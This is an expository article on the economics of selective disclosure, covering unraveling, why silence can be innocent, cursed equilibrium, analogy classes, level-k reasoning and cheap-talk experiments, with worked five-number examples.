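# How truthful selective disclosure misleads boundedly rational receivers

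## Why silence should count as bad news

Selective disclosure means showing some true information and holding back the rest. Economists and game theorists study it as a game between a sender, who has information and chooses what to show, and a receiver, who forms a belief from what the sender shows and often acts on it by buying, voting, lending or convicting. The receiver wants an accurate picture, but the sender usually wants a favorable one.

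How a receiver should interpret silence depends largely on whether the sender can lie. In verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold information but cannot state anything false, because the receiver can check the claim or a court will punish a false one. In cheap talk, messages are free and unverified, so the sender can say anything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the difference with two sellers. A jeweler who states the weight of a diamond makes a claim that anyone can check with a scale. A doctor's claim that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" can't be checked, since nobody has defined "best". Selective disclosure is like the jeweler's claim in that every statement is true, but it can mislead through what it omits.

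Senders can leave out information through concealment, which means showing less evidence than they could. An article on the economics site VoxEU gives the example of a restaurant that says nothing about its hygiene grade of B. Senders can also leave out information through selection, which means choosing the most favorable items from a larger pool, even when they fill all the available space. Mutual fund companies, for example, tend to advertise their better-performing funds. An advertisement with three excellent funds has no obvious gap, and a reader has to wonder how many other funds the company runs. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) models both cases using N, the number of pieces of evidence the sender holds, and K, the most the sender can show. When K equals N, the sender can only conceal, and when N is much larger than K, the sender mainly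 selects.

The best-known result about verifiable disclosure is that concealment should fail. If receivers think carefully, silence gives the sender away.

### The unraveling argument

Suppose a sender sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and may show it or stay silent but cannot show a false number. The receiver then guesses the number, earning more the closer the guess is to the truth, while the sender earns more the higher the guess. Both know these rules. Under the usual squared-error penalty, the receiver's best guess is the average of the numbers that remain possible, weighted by their likelihood. When the sender shows a 4, the receiver guesses 4, but when the sender stays silent, the receiver must work out which numbers the sender might be withholding.

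Say the receiver starts by reading nothing into silence and guesses 3, the average of all five numbers. A sender with a 4 or a 5 then does better by showing it. Only 1, 2 and 3 could still be hidden, and their average is 2. Once the receiver guesses 2 after silence, a sender with a 3 also does better by showing it. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a sender with a 2 shows it too. The receiver then guesses 1 after silence, and every sender except the one with the worst number has disclosed. Economists call this unraveling.

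These rounds of reasoning help find the answer, but the proof doesn't need them. In an equilibrium, neither party gains by changing plans, and the receiver's guesses match what senders actually do. Suppose that in some equilibrium senders with two or more different numbers stay silent. The receiver's guess after silence is an average of those numbers, so it is below the highest of them, and the sender with the highest number would gain by showing it. This contradicts equilibrium, so at most one number can go undisclosed. That number can only be 1. If it were higher, the receiver would guess it after silence, and a sender with a 1 would gain by staying silent too. If even the sender with a 1 discloses, the receiver must still guess 1 after an unexpected silence, or that sender would switch to staying silent.

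*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the result by a different route, which shows that senders can gain from silence on average only if the receiver makes a mistake. Each sender can secure a guess equal to its number by showing it, so no sender accepts a lower guess. But a receiver who draws correct inferences cannot overestimate on average, so the guesses across the five numbers must add up to 15, as the numbers themselves do. Since no guess is too low and the totals match, every guess equals its number. If the receiver instead always guesses 3 after silence, the guesses are 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5. These add up to 18, so the average guess is 3.6 instead of 3, and senders gain an average of 0.6 from the receiver's mistake.

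Milgrom models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. Milgrom proves that the salesman discloses everything in every equilibrium where the buyer responds sensibly to any report. Without that condition, there is also an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman therefore makes only uninformative ones.

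Vague statements do not help the sender either. In Grossman's example, a seller offers a box that holds between zero and 100 apples and may label it with any true statement, such as "at least six." A buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven." The buyer should also assume that an unlabeled box is empty. This reasoning requires no history with the seller. Grossman studies a monopolist who will never meet the customer again, because hiding bad news looks most attractive in that case, and finds that hiding it still does not benefit the seller.

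Laws against lying are common. If unraveling works, they are enough, and we don't also need laws that force sellers to reveal particular facts, at least where disclosure costs nothing. How far we can trust this conclusion depends on the assumptions behind the proof.

### What the argument assumes

Unraveling requires disclosure to be free, or nearly so. Suppose showing the number costs the sender half a point. A sender with a 2 who shows it nets 1.5, which is what silence earns if the receiver expects it from 1 and 2 alike. Both can then stay silent, and the guess of 1.5 is correct on average. At a cost of 2 points, there is an equilibrium in which even a sender with a 5 stays silent, since 5 minus 2 is no better than the guess of 3 that universal silence brings. A cost of a quarter of a point changes nothing in this game. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) states the general rule that a cost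 prevents unraveling only if it is large enough to offset the benefit of disclosing. Smith notes in the Stanford lecture slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that senders as a group gain nothing from disclosing, because correct guesses average 3 whatever they reveal, and they still bear the cost. They would be better off if they could all promise in advance to stay silent.

The receiver must also know what the sender wants. Suppose half of all senders want a high guess, half want a low one, and the receiver cannot tell them apart. Senders who want a high guess hide the 1 and the 2, and those who want a low guess hide the 4 and the 5, so the right guess after silence is 3. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) similarly proves that when a seller's profit from a product is hidden from the buyer and might be positive or negative, every equilibrium involves only partial disclosure.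 When the buyer can see the profit, full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

Some senders do not want to reveal their information. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) describes a buyer who could prove to a monopolist exactly how much she values the product. She would be foolish to do so, because the monopolist would charge her that amount. In such settings many outcomes are possible, from full revelation to none.

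The argument also assumes, less obviously, that the receiver can adjust the response in small steps. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines receivers who choose among a few options, such as a consumer choosing between products. In the five-number game, suppose the receiver can only buy or decline, and buying makes sense whenever the expected number is at least 2.5. If every sender stays silent, the expected number is 3 and the receiver buys. Even the sender with a 5 then gains nothing by showing the number, so all senders stay silent.

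The unraveling proof requires skeptical inference, which means lowering one's estimate because of what the sender chose to show or withhold. A naive receiver takes disclosed evidence at face value and learns nothing from silence. Real receivers fall somewhere in between. In laboratory versions of the game they are usually too trusting, and a person can understand the rules and still give too little weight to the sender's motives. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) cites a proof that unraveling breaks down when receivers may be unaware that the undisclosed feature exists. For example, a diner who has never heard of hygiene grades will not wonder why a restaurant has not posted one.

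### When silence is innocent

The remaining assumption is that the receiver knows the sender has something to show, which is often doubtful in practice. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as annual earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. By the unraveling argument, they should publish all of it. One of his explanations is that investors may not know whether a manager has such information, and a manager who has none cannot prove that they have none.

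Suppose that in the five-number game, the sender never gets to see the number half the time. Ten typical senders would then include five who know nothing and five who hold the numbers 1 to 5, one each. The senders with 3, 4 and 5 show their numbers. Those with 1 and 2 stay silent, as do the five uninformed senders, who have nothing to show. The unseen numbers average 3, so the right guess after silence is the average across all seven silent senders, (5 × 3 + 1 + 2) / 7, or about 2.57. Because this is higher than 2 but lower than 3, the sender with a 2 prefers to hide it and the sender with a 3 prefers to show it.

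In general, let *p* be the chance that the sender is uninformed, *q* the chance that an informed sender stays silent, and *m* the average of the numbers that informed senders withhold. The correct guess after silence is then

(*p* × 3 + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *m*) / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

A rational receiver's estimate after silence is an average over two cases, one where the sender has nothing to disclose and one where the sender is hiding bad news, each weighted by how common it is. The table gives the equilibrium for several values of *p*.

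| Chance that the sender is uninformed | Numbers that informed senders hide | Correct guess after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.71 |
| 20% | 1 and 2 | 2.08 |
| 50% | 1 and 2 | 2.57 |
| 90% | 1 and 2 | 2.94 |

Even if only one sender in ten has nothing to show, the correct guess after silence is 1.71, well above the worst case. As long as some senders are informed, though, the guess stays below the average of 3. Smith proves that the price after silence is also below the overall average for any continuous distribution of values. Silence is therefore bad news, but how bad depends on how often senders have nothing to report.

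The uninformed senders lose under this arrangement. In the ten-sender case, the senders with 1 and 2 get guesses that are too high by 1.57 and 0.57, and each of the five uninformed senders gets a guess that is too low by 0.43 on average. The gains and losses cancel. An uninformed sender would prove its ignorance if it could. Milgrom saw this difficulty in his own model, which in effect treats the statement "I have reported everything I know" as something the buyer can check. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies the same weakness in several later models, where unraveling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove a lack of it.

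Outside news occasionally exposes a sender who was pretending not to have the number. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) considers what happens when investors learn bad news on their own. In the five-number game, suppose receivers learn that the number is no higher than 2. Their guess after silence drops below 1.5, so a sender who has been hiding a 2 now gains by showing it, which reveals that the sender had the number before.

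Smith thinks ignorance is a plausible excuse for silence from drug companies, because outsiders cannot predict when trial results will arrive. Smith finds the excuse much less plausible when a firm gives no earnings guidance, since the firm almost certainly knows something useful about its own earnings.

### What counts as misled

If silence can be innocent, a receiver who gives a silent sender some benefit of the doubt may be reasoning correctly. A belief that turns out too favorable is therefore not always a sign of deception. A receiver counts as misled when the message leaves them with a belief that is further from the truth, in the sender's favor, than a correct inference from the same message would give.

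In the game where half the senders are uninformed, suppose a silent sender is hiding a 1. A receiver who guesses 2.57, the average value among silent senders, is far off because of bad luck, not a mistake. A receiver who guesses 3 is misled by 0.43. A receiver who guesses 1 is right in this case but would undervalue silent senders, most of whom have hidden nothing, by more than 1.5 points on average.

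The correct inference depends on what senders do, which may differ from what they would do in equilibrium. In the earlier game, where every sender is informed, senders with 1 and 2 might both stay silent because they expect trusting receivers. The correct guess after silence would then be 1.5. The unraveling proof's guess of 1 would be slightly too low, and a guess of 3 would be far too high.

A single case can also mislead the observer. If an uninformed sender's unseen number is a 5, the naive guess of 3 is closer to the truth than the correct guess of 2.57. The error in the naive guess shows up only on average, over many encounters. Experimenters can calculate it because they set the odds and record which numbers senders withhold. Researchers studying real companies first have to estimate how often a silent firm had anything to disclose.

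The same standard applies to selection, where there may be no silence to notice. Milgrom also studies a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. He shows an equilibrium in which the salesman presents the most favorable items and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the weakest item shown. Suppose a sender draws two numbers from 1 to 5 and shows only the higher one, a 4. The hidden number then averages about 2.29. A receiver who treats the 4 as a random pick will estimate the hidden number at 3, about 0.7 too high, even though the sender showed a true number and had room for only one.

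## Cursed equilibrium and analogy-based reasoning

A receiver has to connect what senders do with what they know to interpret silence correctly, and many people make this connection only partly. In *Cursed Equilibrium*, Eyster and Rabin (2005) model such people as players who know how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. The name refers to the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to overpay for an object of uncertain value. A bidder often wins because the other bidders had less favorable information about its value, and a bidder who overlooks this pays too much.

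One of their examples is a used car with a fixed price of $1,000. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the seller knows which it is. A seller with a good car won't sell it for $1,000, so only lemons are for sale. A buyer who ignores this expects the car to be worth $1,500 and buys it, while a buyer who half understands it expects $750 and doesn't buy.

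### How the model works

Eyster and Rabin measure the mistake with a number χ (chi) between 0 and 1. A player gives weight χ to others acting the same way whatever they know, and weight 1 − χ to the way they really act. In a χ-cursed equilibrium, all players do what is best for them given these beliefs. This is the standard equilibrium when χ is 0, while players are fully cursed when χ is 1 and infer nothing from what others do.

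Suppose that in the five-number game, where every sender knows the number, senders with a 1 or 2 stay silent and the rest show their numbers. Silence then occurs 40% of the time. A receiver with χ = 1/2 knows this overall rate but only partly accounts for how silence depends on the number. The receiver thinks senders with a 1 or 2 stay silent 70% of the time, halfway between the true 100% and the average 40%, and senders with a 3, 4 or 5 stay silent 20% of the time. After silence, Bayes' rule gives 1 and 2 a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 / 0.4 = 0.35 each, and the other numbers 0.1 each. The receiver therefore guesses 2.25, while the correct guess is 1.5.

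The general formula is simple. Let *p*(*t*) be the probability of number *t* before the receiver learns anything (the prior), *s*(*t*) the chance that a sender with that number stays silent, and *S* the overall chance of silence. The receiver's belief in *t* after silence is

*p*(*t*) × [χ*S* + (1 − χ)*s*(*t*)] / *S* = χ × *p*(*t*) + (1 − χ) × *p*(*t*)*s*(*t*) / *S*.

The last fraction, *p*(*t*)*s*(*t*) / *S*, is the correct posterior belief after silence. A cursed receiver's belief is therefore (1 − χ) times the correct posterior plus χ times the prior. Because guesses are averages, the guess after silence is likewise (1 − χ) times the correct guess plus χ times 3.

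Eyster and Rabin define cursed equilibrium only for games in which a player's options do not depend on what the player knows. Disclosure games do not meet this condition, because a sender whose number is 2 cannot show a 4. To apply the idea to disclosure, Eyster and Rabin add the assumption that receivers fully believe whatever the sender reveals, so cursedness affects only how receivers interpret silence.

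### Who stays silent at each level of χ

A sender stays silent if the guess after silence is at least as high as the sender's own number. If only the 1 is hidden, that guess is 1 + 2χ, and a sender with a 2 is willing to show it if χ is at most 1/2. If the 1 and the 2 are both hidden, the guess is 1.5 + 1.5χ, and a sender with a 2 is willing to hide it if χ is at least 1/3. A sender with a 3 has no reason to hide it unless χ is 1, when the guess after silence is exactly 3. Senders with a 4 or a 5 always disclose.

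| χ | Numbers that senders hide | Correct guess after silence | Cursed receiver's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 0.4 | 1 and 2 | 1.50 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 2 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 1 and 2 | 1.50 | 2.63 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

When χ is between 1/3 and 1/2, there is one equilibrium in which only the 1 is hidden and another in which both the 1 and the 2 are hidden. Senders with a 2 who stay silent raise the silent group's average, which makes silence more attractive to others with a 2. At χ = 0.4, there is also an equilibrium in which a sender with a 2 stays silent half the time and the guess after silence is exactly 2. At χ = 1/2, a sender with a 2 is indifferent if only the 1 is hidden, so if even a few of them stay silent, the rest will prefer silence too.

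The effect on receivers depends on which equilibrium arises. At χ = 0.4, they overestimate a silent sender by 0.8 if only the 1 is hidden and by 0.6 if the 2 is hidden as well. But silence is twice as common when both are hidden, so senders as a group gain more from it.

The overlap exists because there are gaps between the numbers. Eyster and Rabin study a continuous version, where a politician's secret is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the politician wants voters to think it is as low as possible. Politicians reveal anything below 1/(1 + χ) and hide the rest, so there is one cutoff for each χ. A third of politicians stay silent when χ = 1/2, and half do under full cursedness (χ = 1).

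In the five-number game, an observer can therefore learn little from senders' behavior about how skeptical receivers are, because senders hide the same two numbers whether χ is 0.6 or 0.9. The guesses after silence are much more informative. Cursedness also matters less when some senders are silent because they have nothing to disclose. If half of all senders never see their number, the correct guess after silence is 2.57 and a receiver with χ = 1/2 guesses 2.79. The error is 0.21, compared with 0.75 when every sender is informed.

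Eyster and Rabin estimated χ from existing experiments, mainly on auctions. For auctions with four or more bidders, the estimates ran from 0.38 to 0.89. With three bidders they were above 1, which means that even complete neglect of the other bidders' information cannot fully explain the overbidding. The model also fitted the votes of six-person mock juries under a unanimity rule, with a χ of 0.32, but in three-person juries the errors went the other way. Partial neglect is common in these data, although bidding and voting differ from interpreting a silent sender.

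### Partly cursed receivers and mixed populations

A χ of 1/2 can describe one person who half understands what silence implies, or a population in which half the people understand it fully and half not at all. Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* had already contrasted sophisticated and unsophisticated decision makers in the mid-1980s. A sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may learn the truth without competition between interested parties, but even competition is generally not enough for an unsophisticated one.

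Suppose half of the receivers in the five-number game are fully naive and half draw the correct inference. Senders with 1 and 2 stay silent. The naive receivers then guess 3 and the others guess 1.5, for an average of 2.25. A sender who cares about the average guess has the same incentives as if every receiver had χ = 1/2, so the equilibria are the same. This holds for every value of χ if χ is the share of naive receivers.

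In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) set out a mixed model of this kind for numbers from 0 to 5. Senders hide only 0 if the naive share is at most 2/5, 0 and 1 if it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and 0, 1 and 2 if it is at least 2/3. The ranges overlap for the same reason as in the five-number game.

When everyone is partly cursed, each receiver's guess is 0.75 too high. In the mixed population, half the receivers guess correctly and the other half guess 1.5 too high. If receivers' losses grow with the square of the error, the average loss from these mistakes is twice as large in the mixed population. In general, this loss is proportional to χ² when everyone is cursed to degree χ, and to χ when a share χ is fully naive.

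The difference also matters when receivers make a yes-or-no choice. Suppose they buy only if they expect at least 2.5, and senders with 1 and 2 stay silent while the rest show their numbers. Partly cursed receivers with χ = 1/2 expect 2.25 from a silent sender, so none buy, whereas in the mixed population the naive half buys. An experimenter would need each person's guesses, not just the average, to tell the two cases apart.

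In an extension of their model, Eyster and Rabin let χ vary from person to person, which makes the mixed population a special case. When they fitted the model to bidders' responses to concealed values, the estimates of χ varied widely. Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, point out that to work out what a partly cursed player will do, one must first calculate the correct belief, even though the player is supposed to neglect part of the reasoning behind it. They therefore treat χ as a convenient description of behavior, and note that a mixture of cursed and rational players is a more natural interpretation, though harder to work with.

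### Vague statements and naive readers

A sender who is not allowed to lie can often still be vague. Deversi and colleagues note that a college ranked tenth may call itself a top-10 college. *Simple versus rich language in disclosure games* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2017) compares a simple language, in which an informed sender can reveal either the exact number or nothing, with a rich one, in which the sender can name any range that contains the number.

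Naive readers in this model rule out the numbers that a message excludes and consider the remaining ones as likely relative to each other as before. When told that the number is "between 2 and 5," they guess 3.5. The naive buyer of Grossman's box labeled "at least six" would expect 53 apples, the midpoint between six and 100.

Every sender in the five-number game then has a reason to name a range from the true number up to 5. Skeptical readers assume the lowest number in the range, as in Grossman's argument, so they guess the true number and the sender loses nothing. Naive readers guess 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 for senders with 1 to 5, an average of 4. Under the simple language, where senders with 1 and 2 hide their numbers, naive readers guess 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5, an average of 3.6. Vagueness helps skeptical readers, who no longer have to guess which low number is hidden, but makes naive readers'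 mistakes worse.

Hagenbach and Koessler allow for senders who know nothing, and also find that informed senders and skeptical readers do better on average under the rich language, while naive readers and uninformed senders do better under the simple one. Deversi and colleagues add that in their version, the simple language gives more accurate beliefs averaged over all readers, whatever the share of naive readers. In the five-number game with 1 and 2 hidden, switching from the simple language to the rich one raises the average squared error of naive readers from 1 to 1.5 and lowers that of skeptical readers from 0.1 to zero.

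These naive readers are fully cursed receivers, except that they start from the prior and rule out any number that would make the sender's message false. They therefore keep the whole prior when the sender is silent and learn the true number when the sender discloses it exactly.

### Analogy classes

Another way to model partial understanding is to assume that people think in coarse categories. In 2005, Philippe Jehiel proposed analogy-based expectation equilibrium, in which a person groups situations where others act into analogy classes, knows the average behavior in each class, and expects that behavior in every situation in the class. His original model covers games without private information. He and Koessler later extended it to games where people know different things, so an analogy class can group senders with different numbers.

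Suppose a receiver in the five-number game puts 5 in a class of its own and groups 1, 2, 3 and 4 together, as a diner might sort restaurants into "top grade" and "the rest." Suppose also that senders with 1 and 2 stay silent. The receiver knows that senders with a 5 never stay silent and that half of the others do but, not distinguishing among the others, expects each of them to stay silent half the time. After silence, the numbers 1 to 4 therefore seem equally likely, and the receiver guesses 2.5. Senders with 1 and 2 prefer that guess to showing their numbers, and senders with higher numbers do not, so this is an equilibrium.

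The correct guess is 1.5, so this receiver overestimates silent senders by one point. A cursed receiver with χ = 2/3 would also guess 2.5, but would think there is a 13% chance that a silent sender is hiding a 5, while the receiver with analogy classes is sure that no silent sender has one.

If the receiver puts all five numbers into one class, the receiver believes that every sender stays silent 40% of the time, learns nothing from silence, and guesses 3, as with full cursedness. A receiver who gives each number its own class makes the correct inference. Analogy classes can therefore reproduce both χ = 0 and χ = 1, but the two models usually imply different beliefs for values in between.

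The modeler chooses which classes people use, and the predictions depend heavily on that choice. Eyster and Rabin see a practical advantage in their own model, which needs only one number and can be applied to many games without further judgment. They don't consider the need to choose classes a serious objection to Jehiel's model, since economists already rely on judgment when they decide what the players in a game know and want. For disclosure, choosing classes has some appeal because they can be tied to categories that people plausibly use, such as letter grades.

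### Does observing silence help?

Eyster and Rabin's definition treats players as if they all chose complete plans at the start, so the order of moves makes no difference. They doubted this was realistic, because people probably pay more attention to the information in others' actions when they see those actions than when they must imagine them. Two groups of economists have since extended cursed equilibrium to games in which people move in turn, and they disagree on this point.

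*Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) assumes that people misread the actions they observe. After each step of the game, a player's new belief is χ times the previous belief plus 1 − χ times the correctly updated belief. In Cohen and Li's sequential cursed equilibrium, people instead draw correct inferences from events they have observed but neglect what they could learn from events that are still hypothetical.

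A betting game that Cohen and Li use, with three equally likely states, shows the difference. If Ann and Bob both agree to bet, Bob loses 3 in the first state, loses 1 in the second and wins 3 in the third, and Ann gets the opposite. Ann knows only whether the state is the third, and she agrees to bet unless it is. Bob knows only whether the state is the first. If he learns that it is not and Ann agrees to bet, the state must be the second, so he should refuse.

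When Ann and Bob answer at the same time, a fully cursed Bob agrees to the bet in both theories. When Ann answers first and says yes, Bob works out in Cohen and Li's theory that it is the second state and refuses. In Fong and colleagues' theory, Bob still gives the third state a probability of χ/2, so the bet looks profitable to him whenever χ is above 1/2.

In a disclosure game, the receiver sees the sender's silence before guessing. Under Fong and colleagues' assumption, the belief after silence is the same mixture of the prior and the correct posterior as in the original model, so with χ = 1/2, senders still hide the 1 and the 2, and the receiver still guesses 2.25. Under Cohen and Li's assumption, the receiver would guess 1.5 after those senders stayed silent, so a sender with a 2 would disclose and unraveling would resume.

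In Cohen and Li's version, only the sender can still make a mistake, by not realizing that the receiver will respond differently to silence than to a number. A fully cursed sender with a 5 would see no reason to show it. In the five-number game, however, a partially cursed sender would make the same choice as an uncursed one, because a partially cursed sender still gives some weight to the receiver's true responses. Cohen and Li also describe a "causal" variant in which people understand how their own actions affect others, which removes this mistake.

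Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, find the same reversal in a game where a sender chooses between two messages. In their theory the cursed player is the receiver, whereas in Cohen and Li's it is the sender. Fong, Lin and Palfrey also show that Cohen and Li's result can depend on labels. The sender's mistake disappears if the receiver's possible responses have different names after each message, even though the game is otherwise unchanged.

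Cohen and Li support their assumption with experiments outside disclosure. In one, by Esponda and Vespa, a participant and two computers vote on the color of a ball. The computers know the color and always vote red if it is red, but sometimes vote red if it is blue. The participant's vote matters only if the computers disagree, which can happen only when the ball is blue, so the participant should always vote blue. When everyone voted at once, 22% of participants did so. When participants saw the computers' votes first, 76% voted blue whenever the computers disagreed. In a trading experiment by Ngangoué and Weizsäcker, 37% of the relevant trades fitted a naive strategy when traders had to plan for possible prices, compared with 19% when they saw the actual price.

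Seeing the event helped participants, though some still erred. In disclosure experiments, however, receivers see the silence and still tend to overestimate silent senders. This is hard to reconcile with Cohen and Li's theory, in which receivers draw the correct inference from an observed silence at every level of cursedness. Fong and colleagues' assumption fits the disclosure results better, while the voting and trading results favor Cohen and Li's. One possible reason is that a vote or a price draws attention and a missing disclosure may not, but neither theory distinguishes between conspicuous and inconspicuous events.

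The theories also differ on what happens when a sender stays silent repeatedly. Suppose senders with a 1 or a 2 decline to show their numbers three times. A receiver who reasons correctly guesses 1.5 after the first silence and learns nothing more from the next two. A receiver in Fong and colleagues' model with χ = 1/2 guesses 2.25, then 1.88, then 1.69, as each further silence partly corrects the earlier mistake. After the second silence the guess is below 2, so a sender with a 2 should now show it if that is still possible.

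Cohen and Li's model works better when the sender shows something. The receiver observes a 4, which only a sender with a 4 could have shown, and so guesses 4 without any special assumption. Fong and colleagues keep the original requirement that a player's options not depend on what the player knows. To fit disclosure into their model, one could let every sender "show a 4" but attach a very large penalty to doing so falsely. A receiver with χ = 1/2 who saw a genuine 4 would then guess 3.5, because half the weight goes to the idea that any sender might have shown it. That guess would be absurd for a fact that anyone can check. Eyster and Rabin recognized this problem in their own model, where predictions can change depending on whether an action is impossible or just a very bad choice. Applying cursed sequential equilibrium to verifiable disclosure therefore requires the same assumption they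 added, that receivers believe what they can verify.

### How receivers learn the average

All of these models assume that receivers know how often senders stay silent, even if they misunderstand why. Eyster and Rabin suggest how fully cursed players could come to know this. In an auction, new bidders may look up past bids without learning what the earlier bidders knew or what the objects were worth. Similarly, a diner could notice that 40% of restaurants post no hygiene grade and never learn what those grades were. Eyster and Rabin doubt that a similar story would produce the exact mixture of correct and mistaken beliefs that an intermediate χ describes, and they defend the model mainly as a simple tool that fits data from many settings.

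Someone who encounters a silent sender for the first time has no past behavior to learn from. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) separates cursed responses to others from the assumption that people correctly predict others' behavior, so the mistake can be studied without equilibrium. Level-k reasoning, another approach to first encounters, starts from a naive guess and assumes each person thinks only a few steps ahead.

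## Level-k reasoning between senders and receivers

In a level-k model, people reason correctly from a mistaken belief about how far others think. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without considering the other side. A level-1 player does what is best against level-0 players, a level-2 player does what is best against level-1 players, and so on. Every player above level 0 therefore assumes that others think less far ahead than they do. Economists developed the model in the mid-1990s to explain how people play games that are new to them.

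The cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004, instead assumes that level-2 players expect both level-0 and level-1 players, in their true proportions. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) describe such beliefs as correct but truncated, because people cannot imagine reasoning deeper than their own. Economists have also fitted this model to data on films that studios released without showing them to critics.

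### How many steps unraveling takes

Suppose a level-0 receiver in the five-number game ignores silence and guesses 3. A level-1 sender expects this guess, so shows a 3, 4 or 5 and hides a 1 or 2. A level-1 receiver expects senders to behave that way and guesses 1.5. A level-2 sender therefore shows a 2 as well, and a level-2 receiver guesses 1. (A sender with a 3 gets the same guess either way at first. If such senders stayed silent, as in the earlier account of unraveling, the process would take one step more.)

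The table gives the guess after silence when the numbers run up to 5, 10 or 100.

| Receiver's level | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each step roughly halves the guess, so two steps are enough with five numbers, but 100 numbers take six steps. People who think one or two steps ahead would come close to full disclosure on a short scale and stop well short of it on a long one.

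A receiver's error also depends on the sender's level. Level-1 senders hide 1 and 2, so the correct guess after their silence is 1.5. A level-0 receiver guesses 1.5 too high, a level-1 receiver is right, and a level-2 receiver guesses 0.5 too low. Level-2 senders hide only the 1, so a level-1 receiver guesses 0.5 too high. A receiver one level behind the sender makes a larger error on a longer scale. With 100 numbers, a level-1 receiver guesses 25.5 when level-2 senders stay silent, but the correct guess is 13.

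Cognitive hierarchy makes receivers more lenient about silence. Suppose a receiver expects half the senders to be level-1 and half to be level-0, and expects level-0 senders to stay silent half the time regardless of their number. The receiver then guesses 2.33 after silence, because some silent senders aren't hiding bad news. The level-0 senders affect the guess in the same way as senders who know nothing.

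### The choice of level 0

These guesses depend on what the level-0 receiver assumes about silence. If that receiver treats silence as a 2, the next-level receiver already guesses 1. If the level-0 receiver treats it as a 1, every sender with more than a 1 discloses immediately. Changing level 0 can therefore greatly change how much disclosure a level-k model predicts, even though level 0 is the part of the model with the least theory behind it.

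Modelers often assume that level-0 players choose at random, but this doesn't work for cheap talk, where the sender can lie. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, point out that random messages are already an equilibrium in these games. Receivers ignore them, so senders have no reason to prefer one message to another, and players at higher levels behave no differently. Modelers usually start instead with senders who tell the truth and receivers who believe them.

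### Exploiting literal-minded opponents

That starting point comes from *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003), which combines such literal-minded players with fully rational ones. Its example is D-Day, when the Allies feinted at Calais and attacked Normandy.

A simplified version has two landing sites of equal value. The attacker picks one and announces a site, truthfully or not. The defender hears the announcement and guards one site, and the attack succeeds if the defender guards the wrong one. Some attackers always tell the truth and some always lie. Some defenders always believe the announcement and some always assume the opposite. The other players are sophisticated, meaning they know how common each type is and choose the best response.

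Suppose 60% of defenders are believers, 10% assume the opposite of what attackers announce, and 30% are sophisticated, while 30% of attackers are truthful, 30% are liars, and 40% are sophisticated. A lie fools every believer, so it succeeds at least 60% of the time, and sophisticated attackers do best by lying. That makes 70% of announcements false. Sophisticated defenders therefore guard the site the attacker did not name and are right 70% of the time, compared with 30% for believers.

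Now suppose only 40% of defenders are believers and 50% are sophisticated. If sophisticated attackers always lied, sophisticated defenders would always guard the site that was not announced, and a lie would work only 40% of the time. Sophisticated players on both sides must therefore be unpredictable. In equilibrium, half of all announcements are false, and believers do as well as everyone else. In Crawford's full model, sophisticated players exploit the others in some cases without being fooled themselves, and in other cases their unpredictability protects everyone.

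In 2001 slides on the model, Crawford notes that it covers active misrepresentation, not incomplete disclosure. Skeptical receivers protect naive ones less well when senders can withhold information but not lie. In the mixed population described earlier, when few receivers are naive, only senders with a 1 stay silent. The naive receivers still overestimate these senders, who lose nothing by staying silent.

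### Cheap-talk experiments

Cai and Wang had students, mostly undergraduates at UCLA, play a cheap-talk game in pairs. The sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the receiver a message about it that could be false. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the number, while the sender earned most if the action exceeded the number by a known gap. When the gap is 4, theory predicts that messages will carry no information and that receivers will always choose 5.

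In the experiment, messages carried information. Their correlation with the true number was 0.39, and their correlation with receivers' actions was 0.54. Economists call this overcommunication, because senders reveal more, and receivers rely on messages more, than they would in equilibrium. This reliance lowered receivers' earnings. They averaged 65.8 points per round, while choosing 5 every time would have earned them about 71.6. They could have earned even more by using the messages but discounting them heavily. The best response to a message of 9 was 6, and to a message of 5 it was 3.

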